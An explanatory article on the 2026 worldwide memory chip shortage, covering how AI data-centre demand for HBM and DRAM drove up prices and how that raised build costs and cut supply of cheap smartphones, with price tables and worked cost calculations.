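# How the 2026 memory shortage raised the price of phones, laptops, graphics cards, consoles and cars

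## What memory chips do in a device, and why they ran short

The memory shortage of 2026 is a worldwide shortage of the chips that hold data in almost every electronic device. It affects both DRAM, a device's working memory, and NAND flash, its storage. Prices began to climb in 2025, when companies building data centres for artificial intelligence (AI) began buying a growing share of what the factories could make. By September 2026, a common memory chip for PCs cost more than five times as much as in October 2025. The makers of phones, laptops, graphics cards, games consoles and cars buy from the same few suppliers as the data centres, and they have raised prices, lowered specifications, delayed products and dropped models in response.

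Counterpoint Research, which tracks electronics markets, projected in June 2026 that the memory market would reach about $975 billion that year, 4.2 times its 2025 size (The Korea Times, 2026). Most of that growth comes from higher prices rather than additional chips.

### The kinds of memory

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) holds the data a device is currently using, such as open apps or the scene a game is drawing. It stores each bit as a tiny electric charge that leaks away, so the chip has to refresh it many times a second and loses its contents when the power goes off. NAND flash traps the charge in a cell that keeps it for years without power, so photos, apps and the operating system are stored there. Flash is slower but far cheaper per bit, so a phone might have 8 gigabytes of DRAM and 128 or 256 gigabytes of flash. The industry prices DRAM by the gigabit, and eight gigabits make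 one gigabyte.

| Kind | What it is | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| DDR5, and the older DDR4 | Standard DRAM, usually on plug-in modules | Desktop PCs, many laptops, servers |
| LPDDR | Low-power DRAM, usually soldered to the board | Phones, thin laptops, and increasingly AI servers |
| GDDR7 | Very fast DRAM, soldered next to the graphics processor | Current graphics cards and gaming laptops |
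| HBM (high-bandwidth memory) | DRAM chips in a stack, placed beside the processor | AI processors |
| NAND flash | Storage chips, sold as UFS or the older eMMC for phones and as solid-state drives (SSDs) for computers | Nearly everything, including data centres |

Memory is one item in a device's bill of materials, the total cost of its parts before assembly, marketing and profit. In late 2025 the market research firm IDC put memory at 15–20% of the bill of materials for a mid-range phone and 10–15% for a flagship, in *Global Memory Shortage Crisis*. If memory makes up a share *s* of the bill and its price is multiplied by *m* while every other part costs the same, the whole bill is multiplied by 1 + *s*(*m* − 1). With memory at 15% of the bill, a tripling of its price raises the bill by 30% and memory's share of it to about 35%. The same rise in memory prices increases the bill by a larger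 percentage for devices in which memory is a larger share, as it tends to be in cheaper ones. How much of this the customer pays depends on pass-through, the share of the cost increase that the maker adds to the selling price.

### How AI servers took the factories' output

Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the world's DRAM. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung had 37.8% of industry revenue, SK hynix 28.7% and Micron 20.6%, about 87% together, according to figures from the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Counterpoint puts the Chinese maker CXMT at 9%, up from 5% a year earlier, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Le chiffre d'affaires mondial de la DRAM bondit de 369 %* (2026).

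DDR5, LPDDR and HBM are all made from wafers, silicon discs on which a factory builds hundreds of chips at once, and a DRAM factory can use its wafers for any of the three. HBM uses far more wafer per gigabyte than ordinary DRAM. *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October* (Rojas, 2026) cites a Micron executive's estimate, reported in the trade publication Network World, that the ratio is about three to one, and attributes the difference to the extra steps of stacking and bonding. If a maker using 100 wafers for ordinary DRAM switches ten of them to HBM, its output of ordinary DRAM falls by 10%, and it regains only a third of the lost gigabytes as HBM. Its total output therefore falls by nearly 7%, even though it processes the same number of wafers.

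IDC attributed the shortage to this trade-off. Cloud companies such as Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon wanted HBM for AI processors, and it sold at higher margins, so the three makers devoted their limited cleanroom space and investment to it. Each wafer used for an HBM stack could not be used to make memory for a mid-range phone or a laptop.

This explains well how the squeeze began, but it fits later 2026 less well, because ordinary DRAM became so expensive that the incentive to make HBM weakened or even reversed. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) forecast that DDR5 would be more profitable in 2026 than HBM3E, the generation of HBM then on sale. *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026*, from the chip analysis firm TechInsights, found HBM selling at nearly the same price as conventional DRAM. At equal prices, a wafer of ordinary DRAM brings in about three times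 the revenue of a wafer of HBM, because it yields about three times as much memory.

The makers could not simply switch back. Micron, for example, had committed all its 2026 HBM capacity in fixed-price contracts, as Rojas notes. ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26* reports that HBM prices fell over the year to the second quarter, which Counterpoint attributed to cheaper HBM3E and the late arrival of its successor, HBM4. HBM4 should narrow the gap with other DRAM in revenue per wafer. TrendForce expects it to sell for $3 to $5.50 a gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). The average DRAM price was $1.90 in the third quarter of 2026, and HBM would need to sell for roughly three times that, or $5.70, to bring in the same revenue per wafer, though the ratio varies between generations.

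By 2026 data centres were also competing for ordinary chips. Le Monde Informatique reports Counterpoint's finding that in the third quarter revenue from HBM nearly doubled from a year earlier, but revenue from LPDDR rose by almost 400% and from DDR by 500%, and HBM's share of the total fell. Counterpoint attributes this to agentic AI, systems that carry out long chains of tasks on their own. These systems rely more on general-purpose processors (CPUs), which use ordinary DRAM. AI data centres used to install four graphics processors for each CPU. Counterpoint now counts two, and thinks the ratio could approach one. In Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks each CPU socket has 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation. Consumer devices and AI data centres both use LPDDR, and Counterpoint named its growing use in those data centres among the drivers of first-quarter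 revenue, according to Telecom Live's *Global DRAM revenue surges 80% sequentially in 1Q26, nears $100 bn milestone*.

Flash also ran short, for partly different reasons. More companies make flash than DRAM, and HBM contains none. But AI systems that answer users' requests need fast storage, so cloud companies have bought large SSDs. TrendForce expected AI inference and big data centres to remain the main source of demand for flash in the third quarter.

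Memory output still grew. IDC expected DRAM supply to rise by 16% in 2026 and flash supply by 17%, both below the historical norm, while Counterpoint's later estimate for DRAM was about 24%, according to SemiMedia. Very little of the growth reached consumer devices. Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) reports TrendForce's finding that makers gave most of their additional capacity in the second quarter to server memory. Counterpoint expects servers to account for 56% of all memory revenue in 2026, up from 37% the year before, according to The Korea Times. A new factory takes years to plan, permit and build, and Counterpoint expects the main ones now under way to start production only in 2028, as the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 reports in *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026).

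### Who gets the chips, and at what price

Large buyers negotiate a contract price with a chipmaker for a month or a quarter at a time. Distributors and brokers sell the remaining chips on an open market, where the spot price changes daily. A supply agreement lasts longer, often several years, and reserves part of a chipmaker's future output for one buyer. Some of these agreements are take-or-pay, which means the buyer must pay for the agreed volume even if it no longer wants the chips.

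Cloud companies have signed many such agreements. By July 2026, several American ones had multi-year deals that limit how far suppliers can raise prices, according to TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026). Price ceilings cover nearly half of the DRAM that customers buy in the fourth quarter, Evertiq reports from TrendForce's figures. TrendForce names the same cloud companies' additional orders for server modules as the main reason contract prices rose in the third quarter.

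Signing contracts early can cost a chipmaker money when prices rise. Micron reportedly signed its contracts before its rivals did and so benefited later from the price rise, according to heise online's *Samsung benefits most from the memory crisis*, which puts Micron's DRAM revenue growth in the last quarter of 2025 at about 12%, compared with 25% for SK hynix. Buyers benefit from early agreements. IDC noted that Apple and Samsung's phone business could secure memory 12 to 24 months ahead, and expected small brands and local PC assemblers to carry the heaviest burden.

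Small buyers get the chips that remain after large customers have reserved theirs, so they can run short even when output holds steady. If large customers raise their orders from 80 to 90 of every 100 chips, the supply left for everyone else falls by half, from 20 to 10. Buyers can bid more to avoid this, and at the start of 2026 TrendForce expected them to do so. Cloud companies cared more about getting chips than about the price, so other industries would probably have to accept similar price increases to keep their allocation, as Evertiq (2026) reported in February.

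Memory sellers also imposed harsher terms. In February 2026, the chief executive of Phison, which designs controller chips for flash drives, said that at least one flash maker wanted three years' payment in cash up front. In March, Tom's Hardware relayed a report of DRAM sellers changing their prices by the hour. A small company may not be able to borrow to prepay, as a large one can, and it cannot safely set a product's price in January without knowing what the memory will cost in March.

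### Prices from 2025 to November 2026

TrendForce's quarterly figures show how prices rose for conventional DRAM, which is all DRAM except HBM. The second column gives the change in contract prices from the previous quarter, and the third gives revenue for the whole DRAM industry, including HBM.

| Quarter | Contract price of conventional DRAM | DRAM industry revenue |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | – | $41.4 billion |
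| October–December 2025 | up 45–50% | about $54 billion |
| January–March 2026 | up 93–98% | $97 billion |
| April–June 2026 | sharp increases | $154.7 billion |
| July–September 2026 | up 13–18% (forecast) | $192.6 billion |
| October–December 2026 | up 10–15% (forecast) | – |

The starting figure comes from TrendForce (2025) and the first-quarter figures from Evertiq's *DRAM prices surge* (2026). Together, the two increases from October 2025 to March 2026 raised the contract price to 2.8 to 3.0 times its level the previous summer. In the second quarter, revenue rose by 59.5% while shipments grew only modestly, so price accounts for most of that increase too. At its Seoul outlook presentation on 18 November, TrendForce still expected an increase of 10–15% for the final quarter.

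Forecasters were slow to recognise how much memory prices would rise. In October 2025, TrendForce raised its forecast for the fourth-quarter increase from 8–13% to 18–23%, but prices rose by about twice the top of that range. It first expected a rise of 55–60% in the first quarter of 2026, and TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* lifted that to 90–95%, which was still slightly low. TechInsights had modelled an extreme case as the upper limit for prices, and its *The Ceiling Became the Floor* (2026) reported that first-quarter prices exceeded it.

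The contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. A PC with 16 gigabytes of memory needs eight of these chips, so its DRAM went from about $70 to $384 at those prices. The price of older DDR4 memory has been rising for longer. Rojas reports that an 8-gigabit chip reached $27.50 in October 2026, its nineteenth monthly increase in a row, which means the increases began in April 2025. Flash prices may be levelling off, since TechRadar reports that one benchmark flash chip stayed at $30.61 in October after 21 months of increases.

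The DDR5 PC chip costs $3.00 per gigabit and the DDR4 chip about $3.44, both well above Counterpoint's average of $1.90 for all DRAM. The price caps in the cloud companies' agreements probably explain part of the gap, since PC makers mostly buy without them.

Dividing revenue by the quantity shipped gives a rough measure of the average price. In the third quarter of 2026, flash revenue was up about 400% from a year earlier, or five times as high, while the number of bits shipped was up 14%, according to Choi (2026), in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*. The average bit therefore sold for about 4.4 times its price a year earlier (5 ÷ 1.14). This somewhat overstates the rise for any one product, because makers also sold more of the expensive SSDs that data centres buy. SK hynix's average price, for example, rose more than 20% in the quarter while its shipments stayed flat, partly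 because of that shift.

Counterpoint reported that DRAM revenue rose 369% in a year. If shipments grew by between 16% (IDC's figure) and 24% (Counterpoint's) over the same period, the average price was roughly four times that of a year before. Counterpoint also reported shipment growth of about 4%, but *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, makes explicit that this was a change over one quarter. Combining it with the yearly revenue figure would wrongly put the average price at 4.5 times that of a year before. For the quarter alone, TrendForce's 24.5% growth in revenue and Counterpoint's 4% growth in shipments imply a price rise of about 20%.

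### The dispute over cause

Nobody seriously disputes that demand from AI data centres triggered the 2026 price rise, but people disagree about why the industry had so little capacity to meet that demand and whether memory makers want to expand quickly.

The popular claim that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, consumes 40% of the world's DRAM is a wrong measure of AI's part in the shortage. That share is the most the company might one day order. The figure dates from October 2025, when OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK hynix for its Stargate data-centre project. Reports put the project's possible needs at up to 900,000 wafers a month, or about 40% of world output. The letters record only an intention to do business, and nobody has measured consumption anywhere near that level. TechRadar reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met about 50 Samsung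 executives, and that neither side had announced a memory supply deal. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Counterpoint's estimate that all the world's servers together account for 56% of memory revenue.

Some analysts blame the shortage partly on how memory makers responded to the slump of 2022–23. Demand for phones and PCs fell after the pandemic, prices collapsed, and memory revenue shrank to a low of roughly $85–90 billion in 2023, *Memory's $200B Inflection* (Bajarin, 2026) estimates. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron cut production and held back on new capacity. William Keating, who heads the semiconductor consultancy Ingenuity, told AFP in November 2025 that this was a deliberate policy to avoid another collapse that would cost the industry tens of billions. He summed it up as "Keep capacity tight, keep prices high" (Telegraph.ng, *Smartphone prices set to rise as memory chip crunch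 deepens*). *Beyond the Supercycle* (TechInsights, 2025) also lists several years of underinvestment as a cause, alongside AI demand. *DRAM Super-Cycle?* (Hutcheson, 2025) describes the shortage as in some ways a classic reversal after the glut of 2023, which makes it look more like the industry's usual cycle than a new era.

The profits give the makers a clear interest in tight supply. TechInsights' *$1.6 Trillion in Profit* (2026) projected that the three companies' combined operating income from DRAM would total $1.6 trillion for 2026–2028, on revenue of about $2 trillion, and attributed the jump in its revenue forecast entirely to pricing power. But these profits are weak evidence that the makers planned the shortage, because any shortage this severe would produce them.

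Besides HBM, makers' decisions to discontinue older types of memory also contributed to the shortage. Counterpoint Research's *Micron Achieves Record Performance Amid Surging Memory Prices* traces the first price increases to early 2025, when makers discontinued DDR4 and LPDDR4, and describes how the shortage then spread to all general-purpose DRAM. This timing is consistent with the DDR4 chip's run of monthly price increases. The discontinuation matters for cheap phones and other low-cost devices because many of them still use the older types.

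The evidence that memory makers built too little capacity is much better than the evidence that they withheld finished chips to raise prices. Withholding chips would have increased their stocks, but TrendForce found suppliers' inventories at historic lows in the second quarter of 2026. In 2023 and 2024, the makers had not built enough capacity for a surge in demand that few people expected at the time. After heavy losses, each had enough reason to limit expansion without any agreement with the others. Data centres then outbid other buyers for the available chips.

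Manufacturers are still accused of withholding supply. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reported in late October that they were still restricting shipments, and that industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for the next two to three quarters. TrendForce, by contrast, expects total shipments to grow in the fourth quarter as makers add capacity and move to denser chips. Both could be right if Han's sources mean the chips left for buyers without supply agreements, because a modest increase in cloud companies' purchases is enough to cut that remainder by a third or a half.

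## Phones under $200

In 2025, phone makers shipped 533 million smartphones priced below $200, more than two in five worldwide. IDC now expects about 180 million in 2027, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). Memory makes up a large share of the cost of parts in these phones, and most of their buyers cannot pay much more.

### What memory does to the parts bill

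In March, Counterpoint Research (2026) published a cost model of a low-end phone, which it defines as one with a wholesale price below $200. The modeled phone has 6 gigabytes of LPDDR4X and 128 gigabytes of eMMC, both older types of memory. Assuming that every other part would cost the same as before, Counterpoint estimated that the bill of materials would rise by 25% in the first quarter of 2026 and that memory would make up 43% of the total.

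These two percentages are enough to work out memory's share of the bill a quarter earlier and how much its cost rose. If the parts cost $80 at the end of 2025, a 25% rise takes the bill to $100, of which $43 is memory and $57 is other parts. The cost of the other parts did not change, so memory must have cost $23 before the rise. That was about 29% of the old bill, and the cost of memory rose by about 87% in three months. These percentages are the same for any starting bill.

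Counterpoint Research's *Reshuffling the BoM* (2026) reports that phone memory prices rose by more than 80% in the second quarter. An 80% rise would increase the cost of the memory from $43 to $77 and its share of the bill of materials to about 58%.

| | October–December 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | $23 | $43 | $77 |
| All other parts | $57 | $57 | $57 |
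| Whole bill | $80 | $100 | $134 |
| Memory's share | 29% | 43% | 58% |

The 25% rise and the 43% share come directly from Counterpoint's model. The other figures are calculations, which assume that the phone keeps the same amount of memory, that the price of DRAM and flash for cheap phones rose by exactly 80% in the second quarter, and that the maker paid current prices instead of using chips it had bought earlier.

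The 58% is probably a little too high, and a share in the mid-fifties is a safer estimate. TrendForce expected contract prices for LPDDR4X to rise by 70–75% in the second quarter, according to vasudev-gm's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Keep Rising and Squeeze Smartphone Builds* (2026). If flash rose at the same rate, the share would be 56–57%. Counterpoint's own later figure is 54%, up from 20% in the third quarter of 2025, as Baburajan K (2026) reports in *Global Smartphone Market to Crash 12.6% in 2027*. If the cost of other parts stayed constant, that change would raise the whole bill by 74%. This is close to the result in *Reshuffling the BoM*, which found that the parts of a low-end phone cost 70% more in the second quarter than a year before, almost entirely because of memory. The calculated bill of $134 would mean a rise of nearly 90% since the third quarter of 2025, which is hard to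 reconcile with either figure.

### Other estimates, and the 40% figure from April

In the first quarter of 2026, memory made up nearly 60% of the parts cost of phones under $400 and more than 64% for phones under $99, according to the research firm Omdia's *Global smartphones priced below $400 will decline by 22%*. Android Authority puts the figure for phones under $400 at 59%, up from 32% two quarters earlier. TrendForce's estimate for a typical phone with 8 gigabytes of DRAM and 256 gigabytes of flash is lower, as Saleem reports in *Memory Costs Now Make Up Nearly Half Of A Given Smartphone's BOM*.

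| Estimate | Phones covered | Earlier share | Share in January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint | Wholesale price under $200 | 20% (July–September 2025) | 43% |
| Omdia | Under $400 | 32% (July–September 2025) | 59% |
| Omdia | Under $99 | – | over 64% |
| TrendForce | Typical phone, 8 GB + 256 GB | 10–15% (historically) | 30–40% |

Counterpoint and Omdia agree about how much the price of memory rose. If other parts cost the same throughout, Counterpoint's rise from 20% to 43% and Omdia's from 32% to 59% both mean that memory became about three times as expensive. TrendForce's contract prices for conventional DRAM also roughly tripled over those two quarters. The two firms disagree about memory's share in 2025, which depends on how much memory each assumes a phone contains and what it thinks the screen, processor and case cost. The price bands do not explain the gap, because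 Omdia's includes more expensive phones, which should make its share lower.

Another estimate circulating in April 2026 was that memory would reach about 40% of a low-cost phone's build cost by the middle of the year. It is unclear who made the estimate or how. The closest match is Counterpoint's 43%, which is for the right kind of phone but the wrong quarter. That figure could easily have been misdated, because 9to5Google's *Smartphone price hikes are 'inevitable' report says, entry-level phones are a risk* printed it undated next to Counterpoint's second-quarter forecasts for more expensive phones. On 10 April, Gizchina's *Rising Memory Costs Threaten Future of Flagship "Ultra" Smartphones* gave "nearly 43%" as a current figure for entry-level devices. The estimate may instead have come from TrendForce's 30–40%, though that range is for phones in general.

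The April estimate was too low for cheap phones, where memory had passed 40% of the parts cost before April began. It was about right for mid-range phones, since Counterpoint put memory at 40% of their parts cost in the second quarter.

### Why makers could not pass the cost on

Makers of expensive phones can save money on parts other than memory. According to Omdia, an older type of OLED display saves $3 to $5 per phone, and a previous-generation processor can be 30–40% cheaper. Low-end phones already have cheap displays and processors. Makers of these phones have tried to save on displays, sensors and radio parts, which are still in good supply, but Omdia found that they had little left to cut. They also could not absorb much of the increase in memory prices, because their profit on each phone was already thin.

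In March, Counterpoint expected low-end phones to go up by around $30 and some flagships by $150 to $200. These increases are similar as percentages, since $30 is 20% of a $150 phone and $150 to $200 is 15–20% of a $1,000 one. But flagship buyers have more options. Long-term interest-free financing, which spreads the extra cost of a flagship over years, is more common in rich markets such as the United States and Britain, according to IDC's *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (2026). Someone who finds a flagship too expensive can also choose a cheaper new phone, while someone priced out of the bottom of the market has to keep their old phone, buy a used one or go without. Gizchina cites a forecast from the research firm Gartner that buyers of basic smartphones would leave the market in 2026 five times as fast as premium buyers.

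In the worked example, the parts bill rises by $20 in the first quarter and by another $34 in the second. A maker that raised its price by $30 in March would have covered the first increase and less than a third of the second.

Tom's Hardware's *Budget smartphone market collapses under the weight of memory shortages* gives the illustrative example of a $150 phone that loses its buyers when its price jumps to $220. A jump of about that size is plausible. If the parts of a $150 phone cost $80 at the end of 2025, adding the $54 increase to the price without any extra profit brings it to $204.

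### Fewer models, less memory, older parts

Transsion, OPPO, vivo, Honor and Xiaomi raised retail prices significantly but still kept only thin margins, according to Omdia. The affected ranges include Xiaomi's Redmi and Poco phones and Transsion's Tecno and Infinix phones. Beebom's *2026 Might Be the Year of End for Affordable Android Phones* put the increase in India at $30 or more (roughly 3,000 rupees) for the same specifications as in 2025.

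But makers mainly responded by building fewer cheap phones. Counterpoint had warned of this before the worst increases, in a forecast reported in TweakTown's *DRAM prices skyrocketing could see smartphone build costs also rocketing up 25%*. Counterpoint's analysts argued that large price rises could not last in the lower price bands, so makers that failed to pass on the cost would start dropping models. By March, makers were lowering their shipment targets for low-end phones, and by July they had cut orders for them significantly.

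Processor orders show the same retreat. Counterpoint expects shipments of phone processors to fall by 14% in 2026, and shipments of those for entry-level phones to fall by more than 30%, according to *Memory costs overtake smartphone chip costs* (Wang, 2026). Makers order a processor for each phone they plan to build, so a fall in orders means they have decided to build fewer phones, while a fall in phone sales could just mean that shops have unsold stock.

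The phones that makers kept in production often have less memory. TrendForce found in May that most entry-level models had settled at around 4 gigabytes of DRAM, according to I-Connect007's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production*. Going from 6 to 4 gigabytes removes a third of the DRAM but none of the flash. If DRAM is a little over half of the memory cost, as in Counterpoint's first-quarter model of a mid-range phone, the change saves about $14 of the $134 bill, less than half of the second-quarter increase of $34.

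Makers are also phasing out phones with 2 or 3 gigabytes of DRAM. Many individual models are getting less memory, but TrendForce still expects the average phone made in 2026 to have 8.5 gigabytes, 10% more than the year before, partly because fewer phones will have as little as 2 or 3.

In India, 5G phones became too expensive for the bottom of the market, so several brands reintroduced 4G models or kept old ones on sale. In the second quarter of 2026, 4G phones reached 11.1% of shipments. IDC's *India's Smartphone Shipments Fall 11.1% in Q2 2026* (2026) describes the return to 4G as a stopgap. IDC expects buyers to face the costlier 5G models once the 4G stock runs out.

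Huawei instead brought phones with its own HarmonyOS operating system into China's entry-level segment and held or cut prices on new models, according to IDC's *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13.9% in 2026* (2026). The strategy worked especially well in smaller Chinese cities, where rival Android phones had become more expensive. Unlike companies that sell mainly cheap phones, Huawei also has a strong premium business in China.

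### Transsion and Realme

Transsion and Realme, two Chinese companies that depend on cheap phones, lost sales early in the shortage. Transsion sells mostly in Africa and other developing markets, and Realme sells largely in India and South-East Asia. TechInsights' *Preliminary Q1 2026 Smartphone Shipments* (2026) estimates that in the first quarter of 2026 Transsion's shipments fell by 15.8% from a year earlier and Realme's by 13.5%, while the whole market fell by 5.5%.

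TechInsights blames their reliance on phones under $200 and their heavy exposure to open-market DRAM prices. Other Chinese makers that sold more mid-range phones coped better, partly because their phones had higher average prices.

Early in the year, Omdia warned that brands relying heavily on LPDDR4X, an older generation of memory, might not get enough of it to build the phones they planned, according to TelecomLead's *Smartphone Market 2026*. The leading chipmakers have been discontinuing LPDDR4X, so brands may be unable to secure a supply even if they pay more.

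The shortage probably hurt these companies more after the first quarter. Total phone production fell by only 1.7% in that quarter, according to TrendForce's *High-Cost Memory Shuffles Smartphone Market* (2026), because makers were still using memory they had bought at lower prices. By May that stock was running out, and TrendForce expected brands that sell mainly low- and mid-range phones to face a "battle for survival".

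Realme's shipments in India fell by 14.2% in the second quarter, close to the 13.9% fall at vivo, the market leader. Xiaomi's fell by 10%, but it overtook Realme for fourth place because of its affordable new models. So a company with enough memory can still win customers at the low end.

Some phone makers could also leave Europe. In January, Counterpoint Research's *Memory Price Rises Could Lead to Some OEMs Exiting the European Smartphone* (2026) identified Realme, Transsion's brands and HMD, the Finnish maker of Nokia phones, as most at risk. They sell almost only cheap phones there, so they have no profitable models to sustain them during the shortage.

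### Buyers in Africa, India and South-East Asia

IDC expects phone shipments to fall most in the regions that buy the most cheap phones. In May, it forecast that 2026 shipments would fall by 23% in the Middle East and Africa, by 14% in Asia Pacific outside Japan and China, which includes India and South-East Asia, and by 6.3% in North America, where 60% of phones shipped in the first quarter cost more than $800. In December, IDC forecast a further fall of 20.1% in the Middle East and Africa in 2027, compared with 4.5% in Western Europe, GeekRadar reports. If both forecasts prove right, shipments to the Middle East and Africa in 2027 will be about 38% below their 2025 level.

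India has the most detailed figures. IDC found that shipments of phones under $100 fell by 74.3% from a year earlier in the second quarter of 2026, and their share of the market dropped from 15.6% to 4.5%. Shipments of these phones fell from about 5.8 million to 1.5 million, a loss of 4.3 million. The whole Indian market shrank by less, about 4.1 million, because shipments of all other phones grew slightly.

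Shipments of phones in the $400–600 band grew by 60.3%, but from such a small base that this was only about 1.1 million phones. IDC says people priced out of entry-level phones "shifted decisively" to this band, but few people who had planned to spend $90 are likely to have spent $450, even with a loan. The growth more likely came from people who would otherwise have spent about $300, and from models whose prices rose past $400.

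Price increases may also be holding up shipments in the $100 to $200 band, which were flat in India, by moving phones into it from the band below. A phone that cost $90 in 2025 and costs $115 in 2026, for example, now counts in the higher band. Some people who used to buy phones below $100 probably paid the higher price, and others did not buy. IDC lists buyers postponing purchases or turning to second-hand phones as a risk for the rest of the year.

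People who still buy phones are getting fewer discounts. Online shops in India, which had relied on discounts, shipped 19.8% fewer phones in the quarter, while physical shops shipped 3.6% fewer. IDC expected the Indian market to fall by more than 15% in the second half of 2026, as brands ran out of phones they had built when parts were cheaper.

In February, IDC (2026) predicted that smartphones under $50 would disappear and that people in some emerging markets could go back to feature phones, which are basic handsets with buttons and few or no apps. In many poorer countries, most people can only get online with a phone, so going back to a feature phone would be a bigger loss than delaying an upgrade.

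### How many cheap phones are left

IDC's latest forecast, published on 2 December 2026, has the segment under $200 falling 66%, from 533 million phones in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. IDC had previously forecast 285 million, but reports disagree about the year that number was for. Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, gives it as the forecast for 2026, while GeekRadar, Baburajan K and 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026) all give it as the earlier forecast for 2027. It was almost certainly for 2027, because IDC was revising its outlook for that year and the cut of about 105 million makes sense only if both forecasts are for the same year.

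IDC expects total phone shipments to fall by 314 million between 2025 and 2027, which is less than the 353 million fall in phones under $200. Shipments of phones above $200 must therefore rise by about 39 million, although almost nobody expects demand to grow. Some of these will be phones whose prices have risen past $200, such as last year's $180 models selling for $230.

Counterpoint is less pessimistic than IDC, and expects the segment under $200 to shrink by about 230 million phones, or 40%, by 2030, according to Matta's *230 Millionen Billig-Smartphones verschwinden*. That would leave about 345 million, nearly twice IDC's figure for 2027. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since Counterpoint often sorts phones by wholesale price, which puts more of them under $200. A recovery that Counterpoint expects after 2027, beyond the two years IDC compares, may also contribute.

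Shipments of phones under $100 have fallen faster than forecast in March, when Omdia expected a drop of nearly 31% for 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *Global smartphone shipments set to decline in 2026 amid rising costs* (2026). This segment shipped 173 million phones in 2025. By August, IDC had measured a fall of almost 60% in the second quarter alone and expected the second half of the year to be worse. Counterpoint puts the fall for the whole of 2026 at 36% for phones under $99. That figure is incompatible with IDC's unless the two firms are counting different phones, because shipments would otherwise have had to grow by about a third in the first quarter.

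### Whether phones under $100 can come back

*Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13% in 2026* (Popal and Jeronimo, 2026), IDC's February forecast, called the segment under $100 "permanently uneconomical". IDC reasoned that memory prices would stabilise by mid-2027 but were unlikely to return to their old level. It repeated the claim in May, and in August declared the era of the cheap smartphone over.

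This argument depends on how far above the old level memory prices settle, and IDC does not name the price at which a $100 phone stops being worth making. A rough calculation can start with a phone whose parts cost $60 in the first quarter of 2026. At Omdia's 64% share, memory accounted for about $38 of that and everything else for $22. Memory had roughly tripled in price since the third quarter of 2025, so it would have cost about $13 then. For the second quarter of 2026, the calculation uses a 72.5% rise, the middle of TrendForce's range for LPDDR4X.

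| Price of memory | Memory | Whole bill |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 level | $13 | $34 |
| Twice that level | $26 | $47 |
| Three times (January–March 2026) | $38 | $60 |
| About five times (April–June 2026) | $66 | $88 |

The claim that phones under $100 are uneconomic clearly holds at second-quarter prices. Parts cost $88, which leaves $12 for assembly, shipping, the shop's share and any profit, and that is not enough. If memory costs three times its 2025 price, it is still doubtful that these phones can be sold profitably, because one that sold for $80 would need to sell for over $100 to cover the extra $26. But if memory settles at twice its 2025 price, parts would cost only $13 more than in 2025, and a phone that used to sell for $80 could sell for about $95. Phones that used to cost $90 or more would then cost over $100, so the segment would be smaller but still viable.

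These numbers depend on the assumed $60 bill and on a share from Omdia that is higher than Counterpoint's. They also leave out other costs that have risen. IDC cited processors and capacitors in its December forecast, and oil and transport after the US–Iran war in its May forecast. Even so, the calculation shows that "permanently" requires memory to stay at well over double its 2025 price for good. That is a much stronger prediction than saying prices will not fall all the way back.

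IDC's record on timing gives little reason to trust a prediction that far ahead. In February it expected prices to stabilise by mid-2027. In May it expected the shortage to last until 2028, and in December it expected no real relief before the second half of 2028. IDC moved the expected end of the shortage by a year in ten months, so it cannot reliably predict what memory will cost in 2030. Still, each revision made the outlook worse, so the changes do not suggest that cheap phones will return soon.

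Omdia expects phones under $100 to remain hard to make at a profit even as memory costs begin to ease in 2027, according to TelecomLead's *Global Smartphone Market to Shrink by 152 mn Units in 2026*. GeekRadar reports that TrendForce said on 3 December that prices of LPDDR4X and flash, which cheap phones use, could start falling earlier in 2027 than expected, partly because phone makers had cut production so much. If prices do fall early, it will be because the retreat from cheap phones has reduced demand for older memory faster than chipmakers have reduced supply.

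The discontinuation of LPDDR4X makes a lasting recovery less likely. Once the leading chipmakers stop producing it, cheap phones will have to use newer memory, which data centres also buy, or depend on the smaller suppliers that still make the old kind. Lower prices would not bring the phones back immediately, because a maker has to order parts, commit to a production run and persuade shops to stock a model that buyers may have stopped looking for. A return before 2028 looks unlikely, but the evidence does not rule out a later one.

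## Mid-range and premium phones

In the first months of 2026, makers mostly avoided raising the prices of their most expensive phones despite the shortage. Samsung launched the Galaxy S26 Ultra at the same price as its predecessor, while phone prices in several emerging markets rose by as much as 40–50%, according to *Samsung and Apple Grew in Q1 2026* (Popal, Scarsella and colleagues, 2026). In the second quarter, the starting prices of premium phones rose too. Apple waited until September, then raised the price of almost every iPhone it sold.

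### Build costs by the middle of 2026

Counterpoint Research compared the parts cost of phones in the second quarter of 2026 with that of similar models from 2025. The parts for a mid-range phone cost 52% more, and memory made up 40% of their total cost. The parts for a premium phone cost nearly 50% more. Both increases were smaller than the 70% for low-end phones.

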